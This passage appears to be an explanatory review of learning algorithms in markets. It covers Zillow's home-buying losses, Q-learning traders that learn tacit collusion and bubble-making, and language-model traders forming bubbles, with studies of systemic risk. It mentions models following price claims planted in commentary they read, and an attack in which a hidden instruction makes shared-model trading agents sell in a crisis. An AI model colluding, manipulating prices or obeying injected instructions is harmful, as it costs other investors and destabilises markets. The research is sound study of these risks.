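If the company retrains on its own resales, its estimate falls to $293,333. That is too low as a valuation of all 100 homes, but it is the break-even offer, and retraining again gives the same figure.

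The offer may not settle at $293,333 if a lower offer puts sellers off. Suppose that half of the owners who do not know their home's value refuse it. The company now buys 50 homes worth $290,000 on average and loses money again. If it cuts its offer to $290,000, more of these owners may refuse, and in the worst case it buys only the $280,000 homes.

Zillow had more information than this company because its valuation model used sales records from across the country, which could include later sales of homes it had failed to buy. Those records mattered a great deal because, according to Barton, only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. When so few owners accept, even a small difference in who accepts can be costly. If a buyer offers $300,000 each for equal numbers of $280,000 and $320,000 homes, and 15% of the first group of owners accept but only 5% of the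 second, the overall rate is 10% and the buyer loses an average of $10,000 on each home it buys.

Zillow also had to wait to learn how its purchases turned out. It had held the homes it sold in the third quarter for an average of 74 days. At that quarter's buying pace, it would have bought about 7,800 more homes in that time.

In policing, selective observation can produce a loop that never corrects itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city that sends an officer each day to one of two districts, chosen with probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. The officer records crime only in the district visited. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer to the second district almost every day. Residents' reports weaken the loop but do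 not remove it. The researchers correct for it by discarding records of crimes found on patrol in proportion to how often patrols visit that district. If two districts have equal crime and one gets 90% of the patrols, discarding 90% of its records and 10% of the other's leaves equal numbers from each, and the model can learn the true rates. The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

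The correction works because both districts get at least some visits. A house buyer could similarly give more weight to the resale of a home whose owner had been unlikely to accept. But owners who know that their homes are worth more than the offer never accept, so the buyer has no resales of those homes to reweight. It would have to use other buyers' prices, or make some higher offers, spending more to learn what those homes resell for.

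### What caused the losses

Barton blamed forecasting errors, which he said had been far more volatile than the company had thought possible, with returns swinging from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The errors ran in both directions, which adverse selection alone would not explain. But Buchak and colleagues point out that house prices were still rising in most places in 2021, so simply owning homes should have been profitable. Other iBuyers faced the same market and appear to have bought less in late 2021.

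Zillow had instead decided to pay more. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, described a plan called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with the rival iBuyer Opendoor. Zillow planned to offer well above what its algorithm and analysts considered market value, according to a passage of the article quoted by the blog Views by the Bay (2021). Investors suing the company allege that managers used "overlays" to raise the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), the court order that let them sue as a group.

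No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027. But Zillow does not seem to dispute that the overlays existed, because it argued on appeal that it had not revealed them until 9 and 17 November 2021, according to the ruling reproduced in *Zillow Group v. Jaeger Cert Petition Appendix* (2026).

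An overlay can easily cost more than adverse selection does. In the example, raising the $300,000 offer by 3% persuades none of the informed owners of better homes to sell, so it only raises the company's loss per home by $9,000, to $15,667. Raising the offer by 7%, to $321,000, persuades every owner to sell. The company then buys all 100 homes, which eliminates adverse selection, but loses $21,000 per home.

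The investors also describe a feedback loop that runs through people. They allege that the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Managers then raised the offers. More owners would accept the higher offers, and a manager with a target for purchases would see progress. But the acceptance rate also rises when a buyer overpays, and the resale prices that could show whether Zillow was overpaying were months away. Barton had told investors that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which gave managers another reason to keep buying.

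Renovation delays explain much less. They pushed sales into the next quarter, and revenue from the homes business was $1.2 billion, compared with Zillow's forecast of about $1.45 billion. But holding costs and interest were only about $4,500 for each home sold in the third quarter. Doubling the holding time would have added roughly another $4,500 a home, compared with a write-down of $31,000 a home. The delays did more harm by leaving Zillow exposed to price changes for longer.

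Like the trading program that learned from its own price impact, Zillow may also have raised local prices through its purchases and so distorted its own model's valuations. The 9,680 homes it bought were only about 0.6% of a typical quarter's home sales in the United States, though its share was higher in the cities where it operated. In Buchak and colleagues' model, the arrival of iBuyers with a combined share of about 5% raises prices by 0.8%, or $2,400 on a $300,000 home. Their check against actual sales is inconclusive because the 2022 version of the paper gives 0.8 divided by 4.88 as 1.6 instead of 0.16. Taken at face value, the estimate from actual sales would imply a rise of nearly 7%. A better test would compare how much Zillow's valuations rose in neighbourhoods where it had bought heavily and in similar ones where it had not. Barton did not mention such an effect when he explained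 the closure.

Adverse selection probably got worse in 2021. An iBuyer's main attraction is speed, which is worth little when an ordinary sale is fast too. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which homes typically sell in 30 days instead of 90, most owners of good homes stopped selling to iBuyers, and about 80% of the homes that the iBuyers' software rated as sound had hidden faults. By June 2021, the typical listed home found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. The model implies that iBuyers should buy fewer homes in such a market.

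But the hidden faults in homes that the model describes are small. When fitted to data from 2018, it estimates that an undetected repair costs $1,490, less than 4% of the $40,000 difference in the example. Such faults matter to iBuyers because their margins are thin, but even if every home had one, they would account for only a twentieth of the write-down. The valuation errors of 2021 may well have been larger, but measuring their effect would require comparing Zillow's resale prices with the later sale prices of homes that it had valued the same but failed to buy.

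Opendoor continued to buy homes after Zillow stopped, so Zillow's collapse was not inevitable for an iBuyer. But in an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, who worked on the study with Buchak, reports that both companies generally lost between 5% and 15% of their revenue. He adds that a valuation error only slightly above 5% can attract enough owners of problem homes to make the business unworkable. Redfin, another competitor, closed its own home-buying service in 2022. The long-run losses suggest a weakness in the iBuyer business itself, while the sudden losses of 2021 were particular to Zillow.

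The best-supported explanation for those sudden losses is management's decision to buy more homes at higher prices when its forecasts had already proved unreliable. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold in the third quarter, the same loss per home would have produced a write-down of about $98 million instead of $304 million. Forecasting errors explain why some loss was likely, and adverse selection probably added to it. There is little evidence that an algorithm drove up prices by learning from its own purchases. The damaging adaptation seems to have come from managers, who raised offers to meet a target that was easier to reach by overpaying.

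## Simulated traders that learn to keep profits high

Managers did much of the adapting at Zillow, so its losses are weak evidence of how learning software behaves on its own. Economists have studied this in simulated markets, where each trading program adjusts only to its own results. In many of these markets, without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs come to earn *supra-competitive profits*, which are higher than independent competitors would earn.

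Much of this research builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which programs repeatedly set the prices of competing products. The programs learned to charge high prices and to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually returning to high ones. Each program could see its rivals' earlier prices, and in the main experiments demand did not vary at random. A trader in a financial market usually sees only the market price, which moves for many reasons. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether programs could learn similar behavior in such a market.

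### Learning by trial and error

Both studies use *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet, called a *state*, and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a *Q-value*, an estimate of what the action will earn in that state, including the later profits it leads to. After each round the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′)].

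Here s is the state, x is the action, π is the profit the action earned, and s′ is the state that followed. The last term is the highest Q-value in the new state. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

Dou and colleagues set α to 0.01 and ρ to 0.95. If a cell holds 1,000, the action earns 60, and the best cell in the next state holds 1,020, the new evidence is 60 + 0.95 × 1,020 = 1,029. The cell moves a hundredth of the way towards it, to 1,000.29.

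The program learns nothing about actions it does not try, so it sometimes *explores* by picking an action at random. The rest of the time, it picks the action with the highest Q-value. The chance of exploring in round t is e^(−βt), which starts near 100% and shrinks towards zero at a speed set by β. Once exploration has nearly stopped, observation is selective, as it was with the homes that Zillow failed to buy. A cell that the program avoids keeps its last estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

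When several learners trade together, each one's orders affect what the others learn, and what the others have learned affects how much its own orders earn. There is no general proof of how such a group will end up behaving in a market this complex, so researchers run the simulation many times and observe the outcome.

### Two traders who know what an asset is worth

Dou and colleagues adapt Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of trading. Each round brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value has a mean and standard deviation of 1. *Informed speculators* know the value exactly, and *noise traders* buy or sell at random. A third group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that keeps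 its own leftover position small and stays close to the value it infers from the orders.

The baseline market has two speculators, and the investors who ignore news sell 500 units for each rise of 1 in the price. The market maker can pass most orders on to these investors, so each unit a speculator buys raises the price by only about 0.002. The table shows the average results from the model's formulas when the asset is worth 1 more than usual.

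| | Orders of A and B | Price rise | Profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 167 and 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 and 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| A breaks away from the cartel | 188 and 125 | 0.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Competing speculators push the price two thirds of the way to the asset's value. A cartel would hold back and earn 12.5% more, but each member could then gain by ordering more at the other's expense. (The two firms that chose their output in Kolumbus and Nisan's example faced the same temptation.)

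Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 for competitors and 1 for a perfect cartel.

### When the price exposes aggressive trading

With almost no noise trading, the programs score about 0.75 on this index. That score puts their profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because two competing speculators already earn nearly as much as a cartel. The possible gain is larger with more traders. By the model's formulas, a cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times as much as nine competitors, so a lower score could mean a bigger rise in profit.

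Each program's state consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. In the example, a price rise of 0.50 means that both speculators held back in the last round, and a rise of 0.63 means that one of them did not. Because the program has separate cells for the two cases, it can learn to trade cautiously after the smaller rise and aggressively after the larger one without working out what each rise means.

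Such a response can make breaking away unprofitable. If the asset is worth 1 more than usual in every round, A gains 7.8 by breaking away once and loses 6.9 in each later round when both trade competitively. After discounting, A loses 6.6 from one such round and 12.9 from two, so two rounds are enough to outweigh the gain.

The programs reach this pattern in stages. Early on, aggressive orders do well against rivals that trade at random. As exploration fades, all the programs trade aggressively, which lowers their profits and gradually lowers the Q-values of aggressive orders. Cautious orders then have the highest Q-values in states where the last price move was moderate. They also keep the next price move moderate, which leads back to the same states and reinforces cautious trading. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest Q-values.

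Dou and colleagues tested the trained programs by forcing one of them to trade more aggressively for one round. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and the reaction then faded. A surprise order from noise traders set off the same reaction if it was large enough. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade drew no response, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all drew similar responses. This is consistent with the programs reacting once the price crosses a threshold, whether a rival or noise traders moved it.

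The most convincing evidence comes from removing the last price from the programs' state. Without it, they could not learn to retaliate, and the index fell to zero.

### When bad luck ends a profitable trade

These price triggers stop working when noise trading is heavy. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 units, a typical order moves the price by 0.2, which is more than the price difference between a cautious round and an aggressive one. The programs still earn profits above the competitive level.

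Suppose B orders 125 units, as in the last row of the table. A's aggressive order earns about 70 on average and a cautious one about 62. Noise raises or lowers the aggressive order's profit by 40, with equal chance. Noise affects the cautious order less because it is smaller, so for simplicity this example ignores it and the cautious order always earns 62. A considers only immediate profit and has stopped exploring. The learning rate is 0.2, to keep the sequence short.

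| Round | A's order | Profit | Q-value, aggressive | Q-value, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| 1 | Aggressive | 110 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | Aggressive | 30 | 68.4 | 62.0 |
| 3 | Aggressive | 30 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| 4 | Cautious | 62 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| 5 | Cautious | 62 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

After round 1, A's estimate of the aggressive order was too high, but A soon corrected it by using the order again. The estimate is too low after round 3 and stays that way because A has stopped using the order. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take a longer run of bad luck to reach this point, but the programs trade for millions of rounds.

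Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. It affects aggressive orders most because noise changes their profits most. The program ends up avoiding risk, although its profit formula doesn't penalize it. When both programs abandon their aggressive orders, each gains because the other trades less aggressively.

The researchers again forced one trained program to trade more aggressively for a round, this time with heavy noise. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round, the rival traded as before instead of retaliating, and the first program went back to its smaller order even though the larger one had earned it more.

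Over-pruning also becomes the main mechanism when few investors ignore news, even if there is little noise trading. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, noise dominates the price, and speculators can no longer use it to detect a rival's trades.

| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
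|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of more noise on the index | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of more speculators | Lowers it, from four upwards | Lowers it |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | Raises it | Hardly any |

If many investors ignore news, the simulated traders earn high profits when noise is low or high, and lower profits in between. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the middle range as free of collusion, but the 2025 paper reports supra-competitive profits at every level of noise.

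### Who pays, and what happens to prices

In the baseline market with little noise, each speculator earns about 54 a round, and the investors who ignore news lose 108, the speculators' combined profit. With heavy noise, the speculators earn about the same, but noise traders account for 20 of the losses. With even heavier noise, noise traders lose 125, and the investors who ignore news gain 16. The market maker roughly breaks even in all three cases.

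Prices also become less accurate. In the example, an index of 0.75 means each trader orders about 146 units, halfway between the competitive and cartel order sizes. The price then rises by 0.58 instead of 0.67, so the gap between price and value grows by 25%, from 0.33 to 0.42, while profit rises by 9%.

The simulations confirm that stronger collusion goes with larger pricing errors, whichever mechanism produces the collusion. Liquidity also falls as collusion strengthens. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little the market maker's own position changes when noise traders order one more unit.

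### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

Learning from noisy profits can also keep a market maker's prices high. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning programs quote selling prices to a million customers, one after another. The customers know more about the asset than the programs do, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, but they also have private reasons to buy.

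The programs learned to charge more when they faced adverse selection. But their prices settled above the break-even level because neither learned that undercutting the other would be profitable.

Suppose that every customer buys and both programs quote 10 cents above break-even. Each earns an average of 5 cents per customer. By quoting one cent less, either could win every customer and earn 9 cents, a gain of 4. At a margin of 4 cents, undercutting by one cent would earn 3 cents instead of 2, a gain of 1. The profit on each sale still varies with the asset's eventual value. If that variation stays the same, a gain a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many trials to detect. Meanwhile, the programs explore less and less, and at some point the price stops falling.

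Noisier profits therefore lead to higher mark-ups. Adverse selection raises the break-even price but reduces the mark-up above it, because profits at a given price vary less than they would if purchases carried no information. Adding more market makers brings prices closer to break-even, whereas in standard theory two are enough to reach it. A smaller minimum price step can make prices less competitive, because the programs have to spread their trials over more prices.

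The programs also raise prices more readily than they lower them. Suppose a program has settled on a price that earns 3, and its old estimate for the next higher price is 2.8. If adverse selection gets worse and the profit falls to 2.5, the program switches to the higher price. If adverse selection eases and the profit rises to 3.5, the program's estimate for the current price rises, so it keeps that price. Colliard and colleagues found this asymmetry in programs that had stopped exploring but were still updating their estimates.

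Longer exploration makes prices more competitive, but the firms running the programs have little reason to choose it. Exploration costs money, and a program that learns to undercut its rival gains only until the rival's program learns to lower its price too. Both firms then earn less than before.

### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent.

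The word "collusion" is defensible for price triggers. Economists have long used *tacit collusion* for rivals who, without any agreement, keep profits high because each would retaliate against the other. The programs' behaviour fits that description, even though it comes from entries in a table.

The term "collusion" fits over-pruning less well, since nobody retaliates. Dou and colleagues include it because their definition requires only that the traders earn supra-competitive profits and that each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. They accept that Calvano and colleagues might not call it collusion. Colliard and colleagues, whose programs have no record of past quotes and so cannot retaliate, do not use the word for their own result. "Failure to compete" would be a better name for both cases.

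Limiting the programs' memory can prevent retaliation, as it did in the test without the last price, but Dou and colleagues warn that it may make over-pruning worse. Antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and neither retaliation nor over-pruning produces either.

### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' main experiments are very simple, choosing among 15 order sizes and remembering one past round. With longer histories of prices and values, they retaliated more effectively and earned higher profits. The results also held when the market maker used Q-learning. Dou and colleagues leave programs based on deep neural networks to future work.

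*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a later study by the same three economists. In this study, the programs have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later opportunities, and the market also contains trend-followers.

Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy heavily together and push the price to $115, and the trend-followers' buying raises it to $120. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers before the price returns to $110. In the simulations, the programs learned to create and unwind bubbles this way without communicating. They also learned the reverse, driving prices too low and then buying.

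This is harder to sustain than restrained trading. Once the bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish a defector. The programs overcame both problems by using a series of price triggers, as long as trend-following was strong.

The market is also harmed differently. In the earlier study, the speculators trade too little and prices respond too weakly to news, whereas in the new study prices overshoot and then reverse. Aldridge had already shown with a model that traders can profit from a herd's predictable orders, and in the new study programs learn how to produce those orders.

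A learning trader can harm a market even when the other investors are rational. In *Trading against Algorithms*, Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) analyse a market where rational investors trade with one Q-learner. The Q-learner's demand depends on past returns, which its own trades helped to produce. This feedback makes volatility vary over time and returns partly predictable. The Q-learner can still earn trading profits if the rational investors have strong reasons to share risk with it.

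### How long the learning takes

Dou and colleagues stopped a simulation only when no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during American trading hours, the shortest run would last more than three years and the longest about 8,500, and no real market would stay the same for that long.

Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in a simulated market, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. On the researchers' computers, a full experiment of 1,000 simulations took at most six hours. But in their main experiments, the rival programs learn together from the start. If two firms trained their programs separately, the programs' price triggers might not match.

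The objection that training takes too long to be realistic is weaker for programs that fail to learn to undercut than for programs that learn to retaliate. Colliard and colleagues' programs needed only a million customers, or about two months of trading at one customer per second. Shorter training would not make them compete, because they charge more when exploration ends sooner. In a real market, a learner with little time to experiment may therefore be more likely to keep prices high by mistake and less likely to learn to retaliate.

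### Evidence from real markets

Reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, is already used in financial markets. According to Dou and colleagues, American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it. But Goldstein notes that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet test for these effects in market records.

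Goldstein nevertheless considers the simulations credible guides to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, does not know that it is in an experiment. Even if the program behaves the same way in both, the simulated market may still differ from the real one, for example in how much noise it contains or whether its rules stay fixed. Those conditions determine which mechanism appears, so the simulations are better evidence that learners can stop competing than of how often they do.

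The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

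If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, but it does not show whether the programs learned to retaliate, failed to learn to undercut, or followed a fixed rule such as matching the nearest rival's price. Petrol stations can also see one another's prices, which makes their market more like Calvano and colleagues' simulation than like a stock exchange.

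## Language models trading in simulated and real markets

The Q-learning traders need millions of rounds to learn, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets and can change its behaviour within a few rounds when given recent prices. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a simulated market where prices depend on the traders' own forecasts.

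### Why forecasts nearly come true

The market copies one that the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues had used with human volunteers in 2008. Six traders play for 50 periods. Each advises a pension fund by forecasting the price of one asset, and a higher forecast makes the fund want more of it. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5% interest. The price in each period is

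price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The fundamental value is 60, because 60 in cash would also earn 3 per period. The traders know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work this out, but nobody shows them the formula.

A trader earns up to 1,300 points a period for an accurate forecast and nothing if the error exceeds 7. If all six traders forecast 80, the price is 83/1.05, or 79.05, and each earns 1,276 points. If one of them switches to 60, the price falls only to 75.87, so that trader earns nothing and the other five earn 848 each.

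The formula pulls the price towards 60, but weakly. If everyone forecasts the last price they saw, a gap of 20 between price and value shrinks to 19.05 in the next period and takes about 14 periods to halve. If traders instead forecast a gap more than 5% larger than the last one, the gap grows. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, but traders discover this limit only when they try to exceed it.

### Which models formed bubbles

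Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of one model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The human volunteers had produced bubbles in five of their six markets. Five of the 15 models also formed bubbles, four of them in every run.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
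|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very close to 60. The other seven models formed no bubbles either, but most of their forecasts were biased. With GPT-4o Mini, for example, the price averaged 26% above the fundamental value.

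Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need moderately capable traders, who can project an accelerating trend but do not rely on the fundamental value. In one test that supports this, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning mode on. o3 fits less well, since it was among the more capable of the 15 models and formed a bubble every time.

### Mixed markets and the switch to following trends

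Real markets would contain a mixture of models. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran 50 markets with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Bubbles formed in about half of these mixed markets. In 12% of runs, the price stayed fairly calm for the first 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a trial of that length would have been misleading.

The steadier models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, must have changed their behaviour. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 660, but its peaks were well above that.

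To study the change, the researchers put one of these two models in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B.

| Sixth trader | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak | Sixth trader's points per period | Points per period for each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 | 406 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 | 388 |

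Both models began by forecasting 60 but stopped when that earned them too little. GPT-5 Mini at first blended the fundamental value with the trend, and this cautious approach slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash based its forecast on what it expected the others to forecast. It earned more than its rivals, but the bubbles became shorter and sharper.

Gemini-3-Flash's success may not carry over to an unfamiliar market. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and it recognised the 2008 experiment when asked. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of familiarity with either. The switch does not require such knowledge, however, because a forecast of 60 earns nothing in a market priced at 300.

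### Markets with limited cash

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had language models place buy and sell orders. In their main setting, 20 copies of one model trade for 20 periods. Each starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, and cannot borrow or sell short. The experimenters tell the models that a share is worth exactly 14, and buy back every share at that price at the end.

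Some models still paid far too much. The typical pricing error (the square root of the average squared error) was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but 0.2 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B and 0.03 for DeepSeek V3. Across all 14 models, a 10% price rise in the latest period raised the forecast return over the next ten periods by roughly four to six percentage points. When the price was above 14, the agents' notes more often described a plan to buy overpriced shares and resell them later.

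Ouyang and Sui then added an instruction to every agent's prompt. The paper does not state the unit of its results, but they look like average prices. The figure was 17.0 without an extra instruction, 22.3 when agents were told to chase trends, and 14.7 when they were discouraged from projecting past prices forward. Instructions against other habits mostly had smaller effects, and fewer than half of the 20 clearly lowered the figure. An instruction that strengthened loss aversion, a human bias, lowered it to 14.1. Prompts can therefore steady a simulated market, though not always by making the traders more rational.

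Saxena and colleagues cite earlier studies by Henning and colleagues (2025) and Muntoni (2025), which found that older language models formed fewer bubbles than human traders, and by Wang and colleagues (2025), which found that newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value. The newer results show that whether bubbles form depends on which models trade and with whom. They do not overturn the earlier findings, since ten of the 15 models in *Machine Spirits* formed no bubbles.

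Market design also affects the results. In *Machine Spirits*, forecasts move the price without anyone spending money, so the price can rise to nearly 16 times the fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui's agents start with only 25 units of cash per share, which makes such prices almost impossible to sustain. Their agents are also given the fundamental value, whereas Saxena and colleagues' agents have to calculate it. These differences make the two rankings of models hard to compare, and newer models may behave differently from any of those tested.

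### How alike different models' decisions are

If many traders use models that make the same mistakes, the mistakes do not cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and fundamental value, since traders ought to agree about that, and compared the rest, such as reactions to recent trends and analysts' opinions.

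These leftover reactions were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because they come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

Suppose that each model's leftover reactions have a variance of 100 and that the average correlation between models is ρ. The variance of the average of N models is then

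100 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Ross and colleagues' results imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.48 between models. If a single model has a variance of 100, averaging ten models lowers it to 53, and averaging more can't bring it below 48. Averaging ten independent models would lower it to 10.

Similar decisions can make prices more or less accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the price followed the fundamental value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The effect reversed when every model read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. Under that condition, a market of only language models had an average pricing error five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on a lower value, so this result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read.

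Models can also converge on live market news. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents used four model families. In each family, one group of ten worked in isolation and four groups could read one another's messages or notes.

All 50 agents based on Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second, so similar trades don't prove that agents copied each other. In two other model families, communication seems to have made the agents' investments more similar. Excluding funds that track the S&P 500, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in the same holdings, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups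 that communicated. There was only one group of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### When automatic selling matters more than shared models

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, asks what would happen if automated advisers managed a sizeable share of the stock market. The simulation has 20 shares whose underlying returns come from American data for 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent forms a view of the shares that combines a part common to all language models, a part specific to one provider's model, and a part specific to the client. It checks the client's risk, then trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli takes the similarity of their views from Ross and colleagues' measurements.

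One company's chatbot accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. With shares this unequal, the combined views of millions of clients vary as much as those of about two independent investors. Even with countless small providers, the equivalent number of independent investors would be only 3.5, because the models have so much in common.

In this model, however, shared views cause crowding in single shares rather than market-wide selling, because an agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells another to buy it. If a million agents make the same trade, one share rises and the other falls, while the index hardly moves.

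Market-wide selling comes from automatic risk rules. Half of the clients have a *volatility target*, which reduces their shareholdings when prices swing more. Three in ten have a loss limit, which halves their shareholdings once they have lost 15% from their peak. A sharp fall in prices triggers both rules in many accounts at once, and the resulting sales push prices lower and volatility higher. The rules move money out of shares altogether, so no purchases offset the sales.

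Kohli measures the damage by the five-day fall in the index caused by the agents' own trades, using the size of fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. These falls are roughly one and a half to two times as large as with traditional automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client once a month on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility rises only from 19.5% a year without the agents to 19.7% when they manage 15% of the market. It also barely changes in Aldridge's model.

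Sharing models has a much larger effect when one of them fails. If false information reaches only the provider that serves 80% of clients, the index falls by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% if it reaches only one of ten equal-sized providers. If it reaches every provider, the number of providers makes almost no difference.

The table shows how several remedies change the measure of market-wide selling when agents manage 5% of the market.

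| Remedy | Change in the extreme five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| More personalised views | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' trading once it reaches 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three remedies together | −63% |

Adding noise makes agents trade far more and costs clients the equivalent of 2.3% a year. The last three remedies together cost clients no measurable amount. They work because clients keep their protection but no longer all sell at the same moment.

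The best remedy also depends on the risk rule. When every agent has a volatility target, varying the settings reduces the extreme fall by 65% and slower trading reduces it by 19%. When every agent has a loss limit, slower trading reduces it by 34% and varying the settings has no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, but volatility targets respond mainly to price swings that the agents did not cause, and slower trading leaves most of those swings unchanged.

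Kohli also replayed past crises. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three remedies. In 2008 they would have slightly raised the lowest point, because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached it.

These sizes are uncertain. The extreme five-day fall was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another with apparently the same settings. The model also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the sizes, since Kohli tested them all on identical market histories, and the combination removed 59% to 70% of the fall under 14 alternative assumptions.

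Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts more emphasis on using different models. It considers an attacker who sends many trading agents that share a model a hidden instruction that makes them all sell during a crisis. Adding more agents with the same model only makes the attack more rewarding. Kohli's results also favour a variety of models when one provider fails. Neither remedy can replace the other, because different models may still have identical risk rules.

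### Trials with real money

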